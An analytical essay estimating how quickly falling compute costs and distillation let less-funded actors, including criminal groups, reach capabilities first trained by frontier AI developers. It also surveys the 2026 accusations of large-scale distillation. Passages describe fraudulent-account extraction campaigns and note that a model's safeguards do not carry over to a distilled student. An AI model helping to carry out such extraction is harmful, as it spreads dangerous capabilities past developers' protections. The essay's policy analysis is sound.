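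In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of running AI models from April 2024 to late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, so a model with cheap tokens was not counted as cheap if it needed many more of them. For a fixed score, the price of running the best-value models fell by 5× to 10× a year. Some of that decline came from cheaper chips and some from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3× a year.

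As with image classification, how fast the price fell depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest. These prices matter to anyone who already has a model or an account, but they don't measure the cost of training an equivalent model.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), the most recent of these estimates, gives a still lower figure, about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli pooled the inference estimate from *The Price of Progress* with three estimates based on training. The pool leans towards inference because Tadepalli wanted to know how much research a fixed stock of chips could do if AI systems did the work, which is a different question from the one a would-be retrainer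 faces.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for slow progress. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that developers could typically reach on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, the limit fitted to earlier models also described later ones with an error below 2%. The limit rose consistently only for mathematical reasoning. If the score attainable with a given amount of compute barely changed on those four benchmarks, the compute needed for a given score cannot have fallen by much. A single rate for all capabilities may therefore hide fast progress in the areas where developers concentrate their efforts, such as mathematics, and little progress in others.

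Ho's best guess, in the February 2026 guide, is that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and expects his answer to vary from day to day. He also finds 10× hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the measured progress, and that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs.

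A reasonable central figure for the fall in the cost of retraining is 10×, though the evidence for it is weak. The estimates near 3× mostly describe pre-training or inference, while the higher ones include at least part of the gain from post-training and distillation, which a follower would certainly use. But the higher estimates also rest on the least data and the shortest periods. The plausible range runs from 2× to 50×, so planning on 10× alone would be a mistake.

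### How long until a smaller budget is enough

Suppose that the first developer spends *C* on the training run that produces a capability. If the compute requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, and a dollar buys *h* times as many operations each year, the same capability costs *C* / (*r* × *h*)ᵗ after *t* years. (Here *h* is a yearly growth factor, not the number of operations itself.) For an actor with a budget of *B*, the wait in years is the delay from the three-group example, with *C* as the larger budget:

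*t* = ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*r* × *h*)

If *C* is $100 million, the top of the reported range for GPT-4, and *B* is $100,000, then with *h* = 1.4 the wait is about 6.7 years at *r* = 2, the bottom of Ho's range. It falls to about 4.8 years at *r* = 3, 2.6 years at *r* = 10 and 1.6 years at *r* = 50.

The table shows the same calculation for four kinds of actor. The budgets are illustrative, and a real state or company could spend far more.

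| Actor and training budget | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State programme, $10 million | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Firm, $1 million | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Criminal group, $100,000 | 4.8 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Individual, $1,000 | 8.0 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |

The wait for a capability depends on the logarithm of the budget, so large differences in money produce modest differences in time. At *r* = 10, an actor with a tenth of another's budget waits about ten months longer. The criminal group has a hundredth of the state programme's budget and gets the capability 21 months later.

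Errors in the starting cost have little effect for the same reason. If the first training run cost $490 million, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the criminal group would wait 3.2 years instead of 2.6. Using Epoch AI's latest figure of 1.49 for *h* instead of 1.4 shortens the wait by less than a month. The efficiency rate has a much larger effect. Raising *r* from 3 to 50 brings the date forward by more than three years.

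The first run tends to cost more for newer capabilities. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models rises by 3.5× a year. If a new capability cost $100 million to reach this year, the one that the leaders reach next year might cost $350 million. At *r* = 10, the criminal group would wait 3.1 years for that one. Each year's newest capability would take this group almost six months longer to reach than the previous year's, or more than ten months longer at *r* = 3.

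The budget in the formula covers one successful training run. If an actor has to spend nine-tenths of its money on staff, data and failed experiments, its wait grows by about 10 months at *r* = 10 and 19 months at *r* = 3. A group with $100,000 in total should therefore expect a longer wait than the table shows if it starts from nothing.

### GPT-3 as a test of the formula

Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models provides a rough check. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b is a small model released in 2025. Both took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects.

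Cheaper chips alone, improving by 1.4× a year for five years, would have cut the price of GPT-3's training compute to about $860,000. Training methods also improved, so that sum would have bought a better model, and matching GPT-3 must have cost less. Epoch AI estimated from the training compute and MMLU scores of OpenAI's models that methods had improved by 2× to 5× a year. Combined with cheaper chips, those rates give a price of about $270 to $27,000 for a GPT-3 equivalent in 2025.

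The lower price is hard to believe, and higher rates imply even less plausible ones. If the compute needed had fallen 10× a year for five years, a developer could have matched GPT-3 in 2025 with a hundred-thousandth of its training compute, for less than $10. AlphaFold needed far more compute for a much narrower task. A rate of 10× may describe recent models over a year or two, when the first model to reach a capability was trained inefficiently and later developers could easily reduce the waste. It almost certainly did not hold for GPT-3's abilities over the whole five years.

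Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning in their 2024 study. Their trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implied that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but they observed no gain even half that large in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones by combining every modern technique. The formula is therefore more reliable for a state or a firm, which needs the cost to fall tenfold or hundredfold, than for an individual who needs it to fall 100,000-fold.

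### Public methods and equal gains

Like the three-group example, the formula assumes that every actor can use the best methods as soon as anyone has them. But Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. An actor whose methods were always 61 times less efficient than the best would wait about 19 months longer than the table shows at *r* = 10, and almost three years longer at *r* = 3.

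It also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, although past improvements have mostly favoured large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if developers have enough training compute to use them, so progress eventually stops for anyone whose compute stays fixed.

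At the price Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, $100,000 buys about 10²³ FLOP, a five-thousandth of what that model took. If the savings that frontier developers find at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP mostly disappear at 10²³, the cost of the capability will stop falling before it reaches the criminal group's budget, and well before it reaches the individual's. But in the data of Mertens and colleagues, the major-developer model that scored 15% with the least compute took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly $2,500 at the same price. This suggests that large savings are possible in very small training runs, at least for modest abilities.

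## Where the efficiency gains come from and who can use them

The savings that frontier developers find may or may not reach a criminal group with $100,000, depending on which innovations produced them and whether outsiders can use those innovations. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to check.

### Removing innovations one at a time

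In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study of language models. They trained a very small modern model, with 3.6 million weights. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 1.44×, and a newer version of the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its inputs improved it by 1.17×. The two largest gains, about 1.9× each, came from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and from changing how the model keeps its internal numbers within a workable range.

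The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicted a combined gain of 3.43×, but a model with all four reversed was only 1.33× less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse among new ones than it did in an older model. Altogether, their experiments accounted for less than 10× of the 22,000×. Innovations they did not test, but for which others had published results, added less than another 10×.

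### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Most of the missing gain seems to come from one design change, the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to the Transformer. LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, read text one token at a time. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current chatbots, processes many tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the advantage rose from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

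The advantage grows because extra compute helps a Transformer more. The researchers fitted each design's results to the formula

*L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, *A* is a constant and *α* measures how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. In the latest version of the paper, *α* is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If an LSTM reaches some loss with compute *C*, the saving from switching to a Transformer is proportional to *C* raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the size of the LSTM run therefore nearly doubles the saving. A Transformer with 2017-era components has an *α* of 0.089, close to the modern value, so the later refinements save a similar share of compute at every size.

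The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake. In an influential 2020 study, researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. In 2022, the Chinchilla study showed that they should increase the model and its training data in equal proportion. The correction made little difference in small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it brought an efficiency gain of nearly 10× at the largest scale they considered.

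That scale was 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2025. Extending the fitted curves that far gave a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM, including a factor of 846 from the move to Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the same calculation gives only 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over eight years, that is about 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×, and almost all of the smaller gain comes from the one-off switch to Transformers.

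The figures for large runs rest on a very long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so its curve has to extend a million times beyond the data to reach 10²³ FLOP. Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large one in the result. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract gives a total gain of 6,930× by 2023, while the latest version uses 3,360×. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The widening gap within the tested range is much better established than any figure for 10²³ FLOP.

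The paper may also understate how many improvements depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as a 2× gain at every scale. Forethought cites one study that put the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another that put it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP, and each found that the gain grew with compute. Training a model to reason by trial and error probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes. Forethought considers the evidence on this suggestive but inconclusive.

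### Which run determines the saving

Small actors can sometimes benefit from scale-dependent improvements, because the saving depends on the size of the old run that the new method replaces. Someone matching a very large LSTM would get the full benefit of the Transformer, even though their own run would be small.

But developers of frontier models already use Transformers and the corrected balance of model size and data, so a follower trying to match one of these models gains nothing further from either change. Most of the historical gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified therefore can't be used to predict how fast the cost of a new capability will fall.

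A new scale-dependent method would help followers, but it would help less as the required training run got smaller. Suppose its savings followed the same curve as the Transformer's, and it cut the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP run by a factor of 10. For a capability that already took only 10²² FLOP, it would cut the compute by a factor of about 1.4. A series of such discoveries could quickly bring a capability within reach of a state or a large firm, but then do little for anyone with less money.

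### Gains from better data

Better training data may explain much of the progress that researchers have attributed to algorithms. Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, and now use heavily processed and often AI-generated text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on human-written and human-labelled data. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Better data would also explain why models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which methods that need larger runs cannot easily explain.

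*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly compares the gains from newer data and newer training recipes. Patel and Han took a published recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $10 at the price Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the newest data improved efficiency by 12× and the newest recipe by 3.7×. Together they improved it by 15× over the six years, or about 1.57× a year.

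Data filtering may help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost any useful text and may do worse if aggressive filtering means training on the same pages many times. They also warn against concluding that recipes matter little, since many changes to model design were valuable because they made very large runs possible. Their experiments were too small to show that benefit.

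The datasets that Patel and Han used are public, so an actor with little money can download them. Most are selected from the same archive of web pages, though, and the gains from better selection from a fixed archive must eventually run out. The leading companies also have data that nobody else can download. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Filtered web data is a poor substitute for those environments when training a model in a skill such as carrying out a long computer intrusion.

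### What a hobbyist can already reproduce

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that "algorithmic progress" mixes together several kinds of change with different limits. Improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably made training less than 10× more efficient since 2018. Engineers also tune training software to particular chips, but these gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Better data is a separate source of gains. Byrnes finds it harder to quantify the gains from methods that let models handle longer texts, and he doesn't think efficiency is the right measure for changes such as reasoning or tool use.

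Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chatbot. The chatbot matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, using eight H100s for about three hours. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes's rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuning and 8× from data. He wrote the post quickly and says he is no expert on the subject, so the individual factors are guesses, but the total is firmer. Excluding hardware, the fall is about 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year.

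Anyone who can rent one server for an afternoon can use all of these gains, though GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards.

### Differences between developers

Using the best public methods does not make a developer as efficient as the best companies. Mertens and colleagues estimated separately the effects of training compute, progress shared by the whole field, advantages of particular developers and differences between individual models. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Of their results, this figure best indicates how much an outsider gains by keeping up with the field.

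Differences between developers were often larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers in the sample, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. All ten major developers in the comparison did better than the small ones. The comparison doesn't show why, because it attributes to each developer everything that compute and release date don't explain. This includes the developer's data, its engineering and its use of stronger models as teachers. Data probably explains part of Microsoft's advantage, since its Phi models are well known for being trained on AI-generated text.

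Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of these models were probably specialised for tasks that MMLU-Pro does not test, but a developer still can't count on its next run being as efficient as its best one. If a run is inefficient, a large company can try again, but an actor that could afford only one run can't.

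The 50-fold fall among major developers in the compute needed for a score of 15% overstates what a newcomer could achieve alone. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally, so shared progress alone would have cut the compute needed about 7-fold. The trend also ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which was cut down from a larger Nvidia model and trained to imitate it. Minitron's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

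Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, because a substantial part of the gain is proprietary.

### Whether research needs large runs

An actor with little money could make up for the secrets it lacks by finding its own improvements, if the research were cheap enough. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which may be useless or harmful in small runs. They tested several innovations on two models based on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

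Three compute-independent changes together gave an efficiency gain of 3.5× in the smaller model and 1.8× in the larger one. Two compute-dependent changes made the smaller model much less efficient but the larger one only slightly less efficient. A researcher who tested either of these two changes only on the smaller model would probably have abandoned that change. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the drop from 3.5× to 1.8× suggests that even the compute-independent gains were not constant.

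Henry Josephson, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), arguing that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few training runs were at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have.

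The historical record supports Davidson on discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the papers that introduced them. The Transformer, the improvement that depends most on scale, was very cheap to discover. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and that much compute would now cost about $40 at the estimated price for Grok 4.

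Barnett also calculated that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Testing such methods can still require many chips at once.

These figures leave out failed experiments, the later work of showing that a method holds up in large runs, and anything closed developers haven't published. The compute used to develop each innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $1 million at the same price per FLOP, which a firm could still afford but an individual could not.

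Large training runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought observes that even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a margin too wide to overlook. Most small actors are better off waiting for richer developers to find and test an improvement than looking for one themselves.

### How methods spread

How long they wait depends on how the method spreads. Publication is the easiest way, and every innovation in Barnett's catalogue came from a published paper. Publication has also helped whole models spread. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, developers who obtained a model like GPT-3 before May 2022 mostly did so through their own incremental research. Meta then released OPT-175B, a model built to resemble GPT-3, and the main route became copying an existing design and publishing the result.

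If a company stops publishing its training methods, its staff still know them. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that a developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but training methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. They can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Employees also take what they know to new jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research with direct evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from more knowledgeable employers.

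Researchers often move between the leading AI companies. Keenable's *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* lists 46 reported moves between eleven companies from January 2025 to August 2026. The list relies on press reports and professional profiles, so it probably misses many others. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* describes recent court disputes in which companies accused departing employees of taking model-related secrets to a competitor.

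Hiring mainly spreads methods among organisations that can pay frontier researchers. A wealthy state could recruit them too, but a criminal group with $100,000 could not. The group would have to wait until someone published the methods or built them into free software.

Sometimes a company can reproduce an advance after learning only that the method works. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. The release showed rivals that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, and within months DeepSeek came close to matching o1 with less training compute. Epoch AI suspects that distillation may also have helped DeepSeek, so knowing that the method worked may not fully explain the result.

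Secrecy may delay well-connected rivals by only a few months. The Redwood Research post guesses that inside access to an AI company gives about the same advantage as seeing all semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The median view among the company staff its author had asked was similar. The guess covers safety research and knowledge of models' capabilities as well as training methods, and a single important method could stay secret for longer. Rumours also reach people who work near the leading companies much sooner than they reach anyone else.

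### What reaches a small budget

Actors with little money can count on the gains that come as free software, published recipes and public data. At small scales, these have improved efficiency by less than 2× a year. The rate is about 1.9× in Forethought's calculation for 10¹⁸ FLOP and in the nanochat comparison, and about 1.6× in Patel and Han's experiments. If these rates also held for larger training runs, a criminal group with $100,000 would wait roughly seven to nine years for a capability that first cost $100 million, compared with 2.6 years at 10× a year. The actual wait could fall well between these estimates, because $100,000 buys about 10²³ FLOP, far more than any of these experiments used.

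Small actors mostly miss out on two kinds of efficiency gain. Methods that depend on scale save little when the required training run is small, and private data and engineering stay with the companies that paid for them until staff take them elsewhere or publications disclose them. States and large firms can get much more of both, so the faster rates of efficiency improvement are a better guide to when they will catch up than to when small actors will.

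The slower rates apply to an actor that trains its model from scratch with public materials. They exclude most of the progress in post-training and all of the savings available to someone who can query a stronger model and train on its answers.

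## Training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers

Someone who can query a stronger model can train another model on its answers instead of working out how the stronger model's developer trained it. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the new model the student.

The student's developer starts with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or requests for code. The teacher answers each one, often writing out its reasoning. The developer filters out poor answers, for instance by running the code or checking a result against a known solution, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's next token at each point in an answer. After enough examples, the student's answers to new prompts also resemble the teacher's.

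Training on written solutions is efficient because the student model gets a small correction at every token, or 5,000 corrections from a 5,000-token solution. A model that learns by trial and error may get only one score for a whole attempt, and it learns little from problems it never solves.

### Probabilities and text

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from more than the teacher's words. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that the teacher is completing "The patient probably has" and gives "flu" 60%, "bronchitis" 30% and "pneumonia" 10%. Training can push the student towards all three figures at once by minimising

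−Σ *q*(*v*) × log *p*(*v*)

where *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

A customer usually gets only the text. If the teacher writes "flu", the student trains on −log *p*(flu), and nothing in that example shows that pneumonia was a possibility. Averaged over many answers to the same prompt, this loss equals the one computed from the full probabilities, so the student can learn the same thing from text, but more slowly. Even 100 answers would give an estimate of pneumonia's 10% probability only to within about three percentage points. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" strictly means only training on the full probabilities, though people now use the word for both methods.

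DistilBERT, an early success from 2019, used the probabilities. Researchers at the company Hugging Face made it from Google's language model BERT, and it scored 97% as high as BERT on language understanding with 40% fewer weights. Training took eight chips about 90 hours, roughly 3% of the chip time that Facebook had spent on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. That comparison overstates how much compute distillation saves, because DistilBERT started from some of BERT's weights and the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

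### How much compute it saves

More recent measurements come from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. The company distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH are tests of competition mathematics, and GPQA is the test of graduate-level science. The sizes include only the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
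|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, which is harder. Its GPQA score is worse than it looks, because the test has four choices per question and guessing would score about 25%. R1 scored more than 46 points above that level, while the smallest student scored about nine points above it.

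Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, finds such a large difference between two tests suspicious and looked for evidence from broader sets of benchmarks. One example is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so its contribution was at most sixfold.

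OpenAI's "mini" models are another hint that distillation saves compute. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. Using fewer tokens or weights doesn't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor, so Ho concludes only tentatively that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

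Distilling a narrow skill may cost much less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged", with massive gains in some areas, especially for a company that hasn't built its own full training process for the skill. Someone who wants a model for one purpose, such as finding software flaws, could therefore gain more from distillation than a company trying to compete in everything.

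### What it costs a small actor

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one pass over this data with the 32-billion-weight student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That costs less than $1,000 at the price per FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The answers would cost more, about $40,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. A criminal group with $100,000 could afford both, because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the student and published its weights.

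If distillation reduces the compute needed for a capability by a factor *s*, it shortens the wait by ln *s* / ln(*r* × *h*) years. With public methods improving by 1.9× a year (*r*) and chips by 1.4× (*h*), a fivefold reduction shortens the criminal group's seven-year wait by about 20 months, and a hundredfold reduction shortens it by 4.7 years. The same calculation at *r* = 10 would count some of the benefit twice, since estimates that high already include some distillation.

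The shorter wait depends on finding a teacher that has the capability and will answer questions about it. But refusing dangerous questions may not be enough to stop a capability from spreading. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The company attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic gives no measurements and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so the size of this risk is uncertain. It also found that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

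### Why a tenfold gap narrows but doesn't close

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho examines whether companies that far behind can make up the difference through efficiency. A technique that helps every company equally leaves the relative gap unchanged, so only techniques that help the followers more can narrow it.

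Ho doubts that inventing better methods helps followers catch up, because richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying other companies' methods helps the leaders too, especially when their rivals publish. Distillation favors the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If it saves the follower a factor of three to five, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to a factor of between two and a little over three.

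Ho gives several reasons why the rest of the gap probably remains. Smaller students are less capable, and he would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad capabilities. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error by the student itself, which requires compute and practice environments. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use. The leaders can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.

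He calls his conclusion a weak guess, and a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn it. The conclusion also concerns competition at the frontier, but a follower with half or a third of the leader's effective compute can still reach a fixed level of dangerous capability.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained publicly about distillation. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to written testimony by Mahmood. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports. Google also described distillation attempts by private companies and researchers "all over the world", according to Intelligencer's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft*.

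Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

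The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the companies gained. Epoch AI calculates that if each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens.

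The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote to federal agencies accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, which is consistent with Ho's analysis. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

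In June, Anthropic told two US senators that actors linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July, Beijing made a counter-accusation against American companies (AFP, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

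By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot AI between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some exchanges served purposes other than collecting answers for a student model to copy. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure.

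That month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They called distillation the "core" of the development strategy of six Chinese companies. Counts of exchanges can't establish that, and some of the agencies' details look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Not every large Chinese developer appears to rely on distillation. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

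China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations as groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

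### Whether distillation is theft

The Chinese ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, and the American companies agree on that point. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research.

Anthropic objects to how its rivals got the answers. It accuses them of breaking its terms of service, using Claude from a country where it does not sell access, and relying on networks of accounts that people opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. Paying with a stolen card is fraud regardless of how the buyer uses the answers. Privacy is also at stake, because Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, email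 addresses and company data.

It is harder to say whether a paying customer who trains a rival model on the answers has stolen anything. Fortune (2026) asked where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. Newswav's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI* reports that critics pointed out that AI companies had trained their own models on other people's work, perhaps without paying properly for it. The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot AI distilled even includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

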